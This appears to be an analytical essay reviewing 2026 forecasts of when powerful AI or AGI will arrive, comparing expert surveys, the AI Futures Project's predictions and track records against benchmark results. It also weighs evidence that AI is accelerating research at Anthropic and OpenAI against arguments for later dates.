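The best recent source for late dates is the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

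- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance that it would happen by 2065.

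The dates are later without the assumption that the panel will agree on AGI before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of agreement is about 20% by 2039 and 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance under the assumption reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so their overall median date is around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different experts.

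The table lists the main forecasts from 2026.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January | Powerful AI | Possibly 1–2 years; no median | Could take considerably longer |
| Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | First quarter | Automated coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Unclear whether it allowed for a slowdown |
| Lifland (AI Futures Project) | First quarter | Automated coder | Mid-2030, previously early 2032 | Unclear whether it allowed for a slowdown |
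| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May | AGI, as defined above | 2050 | Most panelists agree it exists before 2100 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May | AGI, as defined above | 2047 | Most panelists agree it exists before 2100 |
| Halstead (Lifland and colleagues) | August | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
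| Anthropic staff (Sacher and colleagues) | August | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 | None |
| US adults (Sacher and colleagues) | August | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 39% expect it by 2030 | None |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
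| Mowshowitz | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 | No slowdown |

### How much of the gap is real disagreement?

Top-expert-dominating AI and the panel's AGI are similar enough to compare. The first requires more skill because it has to match the top experts, not just beat a professional at the 90th percentile. If skill were the only difference, the panel's date should be earlier.

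The panel's other requirements push its date back. The system must be commercially available, so a model a company keeps for its own research does not count. It must also be fairly cheap. If the first AI with the necessary skill cost 500 times as much as human labor, and its price fell tenfold a year, it would meet the cost condition two years later. Because the definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, a single difficult one could also delay the date. And experts who already disagree about what AI can do might take a while to agree that AGI had arrived.

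Another difference is that the AI Futures Project assumes nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas the panelists could allow for regulation or a war over Taiwan. This makes the group's dates earlier relative to the panel's. The group admitted in August that it had not been clear about this assumption, and that some of its members had been assuming the opposite of what its documentation implied. Its dates from before August are therefore not strictly comparable with the later ones.

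The panelists answered in the spring, months before METR's report on Anthropic. They might give earlier dates now, but their views on a related question had changed slowly. The institute had asked twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040. On the scale it used, credit cards count as 7, electricity as 8 and the rise of humans as 10. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

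A generous allowance might be five years for the conditions on cost, availability and agreement, and two more for the panel's earlier date. The median expert's forecast would still fall in the early 2040s, about fifteen years after the AI Futures Project's. The allowance is a guess, but it would have to be about three times as large to close the gap, so most of the disagreement seems to be real.

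Anthropic's survey supports this, because both groups answered the same question in the same month. They also had similar views of what AI can do now, so the difference between 91% and 39% reflects what they expect to happen next. Experience with AI may explain part of the difference. About 59% of Anthropic's staff say AI cuts the time a task takes by at least three-quarters, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The staff use AI more intensively and know about unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

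Specialists are divided too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that AI could in principle improve itself recursively, but disagreed about when this might happen. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies.

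Tadepalli identifies a more specific disagreement, about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI. The AI Futures Project treats this step as more AI research, which the superhuman researcher would do quickly. People who forecast late dates often think it depends on something outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. METR's report covers only the speed of AI research, so it gives them little reason to change their minds. Someone could accept that AI will take over AI research in 2027 and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

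A forecaster could likewise accept rapid progress on ordinary office tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government classification of jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 frontier models will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks. But success here means work of "minimally sufficient quality", a standard well below the one in the panel's definition. The projection also leaves out tasks that a language model can't attempt in text, which make up much of a manager's or a lawyer's work.

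### How forecasts have compared with events

The broadest recent comparison of forecasts with outcomes is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). It covers 18 months of predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company heads, the public and Todd himself, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. For his own formal forecasts, Todd also checked whether the result fell within the range he had given. Many of the numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

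| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
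| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. For three of Todd's formal forecasts, the result fell within his range, and two others were much too low. He may have overestimated only the frontier companies' revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

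The largest error was in mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of AI researchers who had published at leading venues. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

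Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A test usually has many problems of varying difficulty, and a model that improves steadily tends to multiply its score while the score is low. A rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will guess much too low.

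Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with year-end scores. The forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. They were about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repairs. They underestimated OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, expecting 60% when the result was 72.6%. The clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they were 20 points too low. The larger errors in Todd's list mostly concern 2026, when progress sped up.

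This also means that Todd's examples are not independent. Performance in math and programming rose faster, as did revenue, because the same models improved faster, so a forecaster who missed the acceleration would be wrong about all three. His comparison is strong evidence that forecasters missed one large change, but weaker evidence that they generally underestimate progress. A similar comparison covering a period when progress slowed might have made the same people look too optimistic.

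#### Predictions by company heads

Todd found that company heads were mostly the only ones who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Readers would have done well to expect what company heads predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. If the same correction applied to Amodei's one to two years, powerful AI would arrive between January 2027 and January 2032. But Todd's rule comes from short-range claims, and there is little reason to be sure it holds for something this ambitious.

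A less favorable account comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions. By August it had settled five of the twelve on its list and marked four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
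- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard that year with 35 points out of 42.

Five predictions are too few for a meaningful success rate, and the site picks the "loudest" ones, which are probably bolder than average. Scoring each prediction as a hit or a miss also hides how wrong it was. AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products by January 2026, so Amodei was close to right about his own company but wrong about the industry as a whole. Whether Altman was right depends on what counts as joining the workforce. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion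 a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, so businesses were paying for agents' work. Musk's and Hinton's predictions failed much more clearly. Musk's is the most relevant of the four to powerful AI because it was about general ability.

#### The shifts of the *AI 2027* forecasters

The AI Futures Project has graded its own forecasts in more detail than any company head has. *AI 2027* made numerical predictions for benchmarks, revenue and computing power, so its forecasters could compare the pace of real events with the scenario's. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Preliminary data raised the estimate to 75% by July, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 75%, an event that the scenario placed 18 months after its publication would happen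 after 24 months.

*AI 2027* had coding automation leading to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, over the course of 2027. At the original 65%, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, which is a modest error for such an aggressive forecast. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd notes that the scenario described its forecasters' most likely outcome and that their median dates were later, so some delay was to be expected.

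The scenario's predictions about people and governments were less accurate than its extrapolations of benchmarks. It had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a high priority by mid-2026, which as far as the group can tell has not happened. The scenario's biggest numerical error was in how prominent AI would be in the public mind. The leading American companies also had weaker security than it described.

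In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its original model with one that put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. Three months later its forecasters began moving their dates earlier again. Other forecasters made similar changes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks forecasters who have published several dates. Only Todd moved his date earlier in 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

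The forecasters were responding to the same news, as progress seemed slow for much of 2025 and fast in 2026, so such reversals do not show that they reason badly. A long run of changes in one direction would be more worrying, because a forecaster who expects to have an earlier date next month should adopt it now. But if new evidence can move a median date by a year or more in one quarter, a reader should not attach much importance to whether it falls in 2027 or 2029.

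Survey estimates have also shifted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 as the date when AI could do every task and 2116 as the date when it could do every occupation. The 2022 survey gave 2060 and 2164. The later survey had nearly four times as many respondents, so part of the change may come from who answered. Still, the estimate for tasks moved by 13 years in one year, so it is not precise.

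### From benchmarks to broad expertise

A forecaster who predicted 2026's benchmark scores well probably understands how fast AI is improving at tasks with clear answers. Forecasters who give late dates usually have other reasons, such as believing that judgment is harder to train or that some occupations will take a long time to automate. High scores on FrontierMath are not a direct test of those beliefs.

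The panel's dates should probably move, but how far depends on what went wrong. In the spring, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Both groups expected the task length AI could manage at that reliability, its horizon, to be about three and a half hours at the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and found a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Recent models can manage tasks of about a working week with 50% reliability, so the panel's year-end figure is almost certainly too low, and AI may manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability well before 2030.

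Suppose it comes in 2027, three years earlier than the median expert forecast. If the experts were wrong only about their starting point, their AGI date should also move three years earlier, from 2050 to 2047. If they underestimated the speed of progress, the date should move much further. For example, progress at twice the speed they assumed would halve the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 and bring AGI in 2038. The benchmark results fit the second explanation better because progress accelerated, but neither correction brings the panel's date close to 2027.

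Mathematics gives the strongest reason to move forecasts much earlier. Todd had thought that AI might find it much harder to have new insights than to solve hard problems with known answers. Many people expected late dates for similar reasons, and in mathematics they were wrong by decades. But AI solved the Riemann hypothesis without being able to do an Epoch employee's job. Broad expertise may therefore still be a long way off, as the researchers who said 2054 believed, and their mistake may have been to think that AI would need it to solve a famous problem.

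Forecasts of AI's wider effects have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Even people who expect powerful AI soon would have predicted this, since businesses take time to adopt very capable AI, so the result does little to settle whether early or late dates are right.

Track records also need careful reading because the earliest predicted dates are tested first. Musk's prediction that AI would surpass everyone by 2025 has already failed, but a prediction of 2050 can't be shown to be too early until 2050. Until powerful AI arrives, every predicted arrival date that has passed will count as a miss, even if the next one turns out to be right. Musk's failed prediction is a good reason to distrust his dates, but only weak evidence about anyone else's.

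## Why might powerful AI arrive within a few years?

People who expect powerful AI within a few years argue that AI has improved steadily for a decade in nearly every field measured, and that a few more years at this pace would make it better than human experts. Many also argue that progress will speed up because AI now does much of the work of building new AI. The evidence of steady improvement is solid, but it mostly covers skills that are easy to test. The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is newer and comes largely from companies that sell AI, though METR's assessment of Anthropic makes it hard to dismiss.

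### A decade of steady gains

Amodei's argument starts from scaling laws. He writes that AI's measured abilities have kept rising smoothly, while public opinion swings every few months between believing that progress has stalled and getting excited about a breakthrough. Three years before he wrote, AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely produce a line of code. By January 2026, some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to it. He sees other fields improving at a similar pace, and argues that if this continues, AI will surpass people at almost every task within a few years.

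Benchmarks support what he says about the past. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix software given a real bug report. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from a few percent on this test to nearly the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, they went from about 20% to nearly the maximum in fifteen months.

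The rest of the argument is extrapolation. Amodei has to assume that the trend will continue. He also has to assume that skills nobody can test well are improving, because his claim about scaling covers only the cognitive skills researchers can measure. His definition of powerful AI includes deciding which research questions matter and managing a laboratory, but the benchmarks hardly test these skills.

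Progress has also not accelerated on every measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability. Progress on three sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before answering. Scores on the fourth, WeirdML V2, rose at a constant rate throughout. It tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks, allowing only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that progress may not have sped up there because recent training has not focused on such conditions. If so, the acceleration may not extend to other areas that companies have neglected in training.

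### Which parts of AI research AI now does

Amodei thinks the trend probably underestimates future progress because AI helps to build its successors. He was more definite by September 2026, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation (Amodei, 2026).

AI researchers choose a problem, design an experiment, write the code, run it on a large number of chips, interpret the result and decide what to try next. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of which of these steps its model Claude can do. The table summarizes what Claude could do in spring 2026.

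| Step | What Claude did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase | Set the goals and directed the work |
| Checking code | Looked for bugs and security flaws in every proposed change | Reviewed code, which had become a bottleneck |
| Fixing failures | Found the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, in about two hours | Pointed Claude at the problem |
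| Running a well-specified experiment | Made a small training program about 52 times as fast; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast | Chose the goal and the measure of success |
| Designing experiments | Designed every experiment in one project on AI safety | Chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules |
| Choosing the next step | Sometimes made a better suggestion than the researcher | Steered the investigation |
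| Setting the research direction | Little | Decided which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to give up |

In the safety project, Anthropic tested whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after learning from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The result is impressive, but the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and research is easier when someone has already supplied a good way to score it.

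Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgment, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best Claude model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, the April model would have made the better choice about 42% of the time. The improvement since November is better evidence for an early arrival than the April score itself, because it suggests that judgment can improve too.

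In September Anthropic began reporting how much of its AI research Claude does, one of three metrics it proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Claude led about 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

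To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The exact percentages are doubtful because Claude did the rating, but if the method stayed the same, that is less likely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

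Outside researchers are less impressed. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train", and says skeptics can see such announcements as business strategy. Anthropic does benefit if customers and investors believe its models can do research. It also concedes some weaknesses in its data. For example, its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

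Even if all the figures are right, AI could do most of the work without making research much faster, because the part left to people limits the overall speed, a constraint known as Amdahl's law. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. If people's share fell to 5%, it could go twenty times as fast. Anthropic expects people to spend their time on the few percent of work that sets the direction, which would allow a large speedup even if Claude never developed good judgment.

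### When would self-improvement accelerate?

If better software halves the computation needed to run an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many on the same chips and have them look for further improvements. But the easy improvements are found first, so each new one takes more work. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for the research group Forethought, framed the question in terms of how much efficiency rises when the total amount of research doubles. A simple version of the model is

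`S = R^r`

where `R` is all the research done so far, `S` is the efficiency of the software, and `r` is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of `R`. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, so the amount of research done each month is proportional to `S`.

Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before. If `r` is 1.5, efficiency rises 2.8-fold with each doubling, so AI does twice the work at 2.8 times the speed and finishes in 71% of the time. If `r` is 0.75, efficiency rises only 1.7-fold, so the next doubling takes 19% longer than the last. If `r` is exactly 1, the work and the speed both double, so each doubling takes the same time.

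The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first one takes six.

| Doubling of total research | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Total | 16.9 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
| Resulting gain in efficiency | 181-fold | 32-fold | 13-fold |

With `r` at 1.5, efficiency would become infinite after about 20 months. That is impossible, so `r` would have to fall at some point as researchers ran out of improvements, but the model doesn't predict when. Five doublings before that point would still change the field completely. With `r` at 0.75, AI would keep improving, but at a declining rate.

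Davidson and Eth concluded from past software progress that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But companies were buying more chips while they hired more researchers, so it is hard to separate the effect of better ideas from the effect of bigger experiments. The difference affects the threshold for accelerating progress. If research depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments, and the supply of chips is fixed, a fourfold increase in AI labor only doubles the pace of research. Progress then accelerates only if `r` is above 2, unless better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need.

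The source of the efficiency gains also matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested the models on fairly easy questions. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was small-scale, and frontier companies may have had different results. But if better data matters most for them too, a brilliant AI theorist would help less than the phrase "AI research" suggests, and an AI good at finding, cleaning and writing training data would help more.

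### Has progress at Anthropic already accelerated?

The strongest evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

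Cotra argues that for AI to double the pace of progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because researchers are only one source of progress. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power used to contribute equally. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup. Research on algorithms also requires computing power for experiments. If labor and computing power matter equally in that research, labor must increase by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.

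She then accounts for faster research using up the easy ideas faster. Companies' hiring used to roughly compensate for this, but hiring has not sped up, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She arrives at a speedup of perhaps ten times, as if each researcher did ten days of work in one. She considers this very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

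Anthropic's index gives some reason to think a tenfold speedup for researchers is too high an estimate. Even if the 26% of work Claude led in August took no human time, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast with Claude's help for the whole to go ten times as fast. This assumes that the index measures shares of researchers' time. Such a speedup is possible, and Claude had two more months to improve before METR's assessment, but it is a lot to expect from work that people still lead. METR's range for the overall speedup, 1.3 to 3, is also consistent with a smaller effect on researchers.

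Cotra notes that if the speedup keeps growing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Informed opinion was more cautious earlier in 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Anthropic has since told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly responsible. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed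 that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

One alternative explanation for the doubling comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts on the forum LessWrong. The writer points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Anthropic's increase was about the same size, so it may be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. The industry's frontier is not moving four times as fast as it used to, which is consistent with each company having sped up once.

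A second alternative combines a jump with a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit well if Anthropic's larger Mythos models were a sudden step up and the trend afterwards was 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but a trend 1.63 times as steep is well within METR's range.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and its view deserves considerable weight because it has seen evidence that neither writer has. Still, outsiders can check the two accounts against Anthropic's progress. If the acceleration is a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic should improve at a steady, faster rate through 2027, whereas if AI's contribution is growing, that rate should increase again.

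### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published how well the company's models do this. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that other methods mainly put it to use. The idea is that good prediction requires understanding. For instance, knowing what a computer program is for helps in guessing its last line.

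The measure is pretraining loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity. A model reads text it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that gave the right token a 40% chance every time would have a loss of 0.92.

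GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If each model assigned a constant probability to the correct prediction, that probability would be 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the later model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50%. He also thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably happen as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that AI itself would contribute to these discoveries.

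Ajeya Cotra and Jean-Stanislas Denain, with a colleague at METR, calculated how much faster pretraining loss has been falling in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They used OpenAI's results for 13 models on unseen code from the company's own codebase. Leaving out an unreleased internal model, they fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, or 7.1 times as fast.

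Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take about five or six months at the new rate, compared with around three years at the old rate. The steepening is surprising because, under standard scaling laws, each further drop in loss requires a larger multiple of computing power, so the line should gradually flatten if computing power grows by a constant factor every year.

There are several reasons not to treat the factor of seven as a measure of how much AI is speeding up research:

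- The steep line covers only about nine months, and the test data come from one company's code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI admits it had little unseen data to test on, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.
- The old rate was unusually slow. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so any ordinary improvement afterwards would look dramatic.
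- OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, progress in the earlier period would look slower than it was. This would not explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

The slow start also suggests a simple explanation for the sudden improvement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in the graph, its president Greg Brockman described a new model as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas that people had found in the ordinary way, and used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that anyone who credits AI for the improvement should first rule it out.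 That seems right, because a company catching up after two bad years would produce much the same graph as one whose research AI had sped up.

OpenAI's loss departs from its trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure of capability, does not. In a note on December 5, METR's researchers suggested that this could be because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research. Data from more companies would help test it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), released the day before METR's note, includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

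### From lower loss and solved problems to every field

Even if OpenAI's loss is falling faster and AI keeps solving famous mathematical problems, it doesn't follow that powerful AI is near. Powerful AI also has to outperform top experts in biology, engineering and writing, and direct other people's work.

Loss alone is a poor guide to a model's capability. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among downloadable models with equal loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half of recent progress may come from outside pretraining, though Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of the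 leading companies' private models.

A given loss also doesn't indicate which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. OpenAI learned only afterwards that a loss of 0.76 was enough for new mathematics. It is reasonable for Pachocki to expect transformative abilities near 0.70, because earlier improvements brought new abilities, but we can't tell from the loss whether they will include judging a clinical trial or running a company.

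Success in mathematics has the opposite limitation. It shows that AI can have deep new ideas, but in a field where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning suits such problems much better than it suits choosing a research direction. WeirdML gives a small reason for caution, because even among programming tasks, progress did not speed up on those that were not the focus of training.

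Anthropic replies that AI tends to fail at supposedly human skills for a time and then acquire them, citing examples such as explaining jokes and working out what other people believe. On the most open-ended coding tasks Anthropic's staff gave Claude, where even the engineer was unsure what the answer would look like, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another Claude model judged the results, and the tasks were still limited to coding, but they had no exact specification, so they are closer to ordinary expert work than a mathematical proof is.

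The better argument for an early date is that AI could become very good at AI research, and then use that skill to build systems that learn everything else. This argument does not depend on skill in mathematics carrying over to biology or management. AI research is relatively well suited to automation because much of it produces numbers that a computer can check, such as the loss of a trained model or the speed of a program. Anthropic expects a system that could automate AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science.

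That expectation is plausible for fields where the necessary information already exists in text, code or data, since a better learner could get more out of it. It is much less certain for work that people learn mainly by doing, or where the relevant experiment has not been run. Someone who thinks there is a high chance of powerful AI by 2028 therefore has to believe both that AI will soon take over choosing research directions and that the resulting systems will need little new information from the world to match the best people in every field.

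## Why might it take much longer?

People can expect powerful AI to take decades and still accept that AI is improving quickly. Research may run short of chips or data however well AI writes code, and AI that is skilled at mathematics and software may not be as good at less tidy work. Some researchers also think that large language models lack abilities that more training won't supply. This last argument has weakened the most in 2026. The argument about chips is still unsettled, mainly because the data on it are so poor. Another argument is that people adopt new technology slowly, but this mostly affects when AI will change the world, and powerful AI could exist long before then.

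### What AI research would still have to wait for

However fast an AI writes code, it has to wait for a training run to finish. If AI takes over a share `f` of the time a project used to need and does that share `s` times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

`1 / (1 − f + f/s)`

If AI does 90% of the work on a project instantly, the remaining 10% limits the speedup to tenfold under Amdahl's law. A smarter AI can't exceed that limit unless it also shortens that 10%. If AI does its share ten times as fast instead of instantly, a 50-week project takes nine and a half weeks, a speedup of only 5.3 times.

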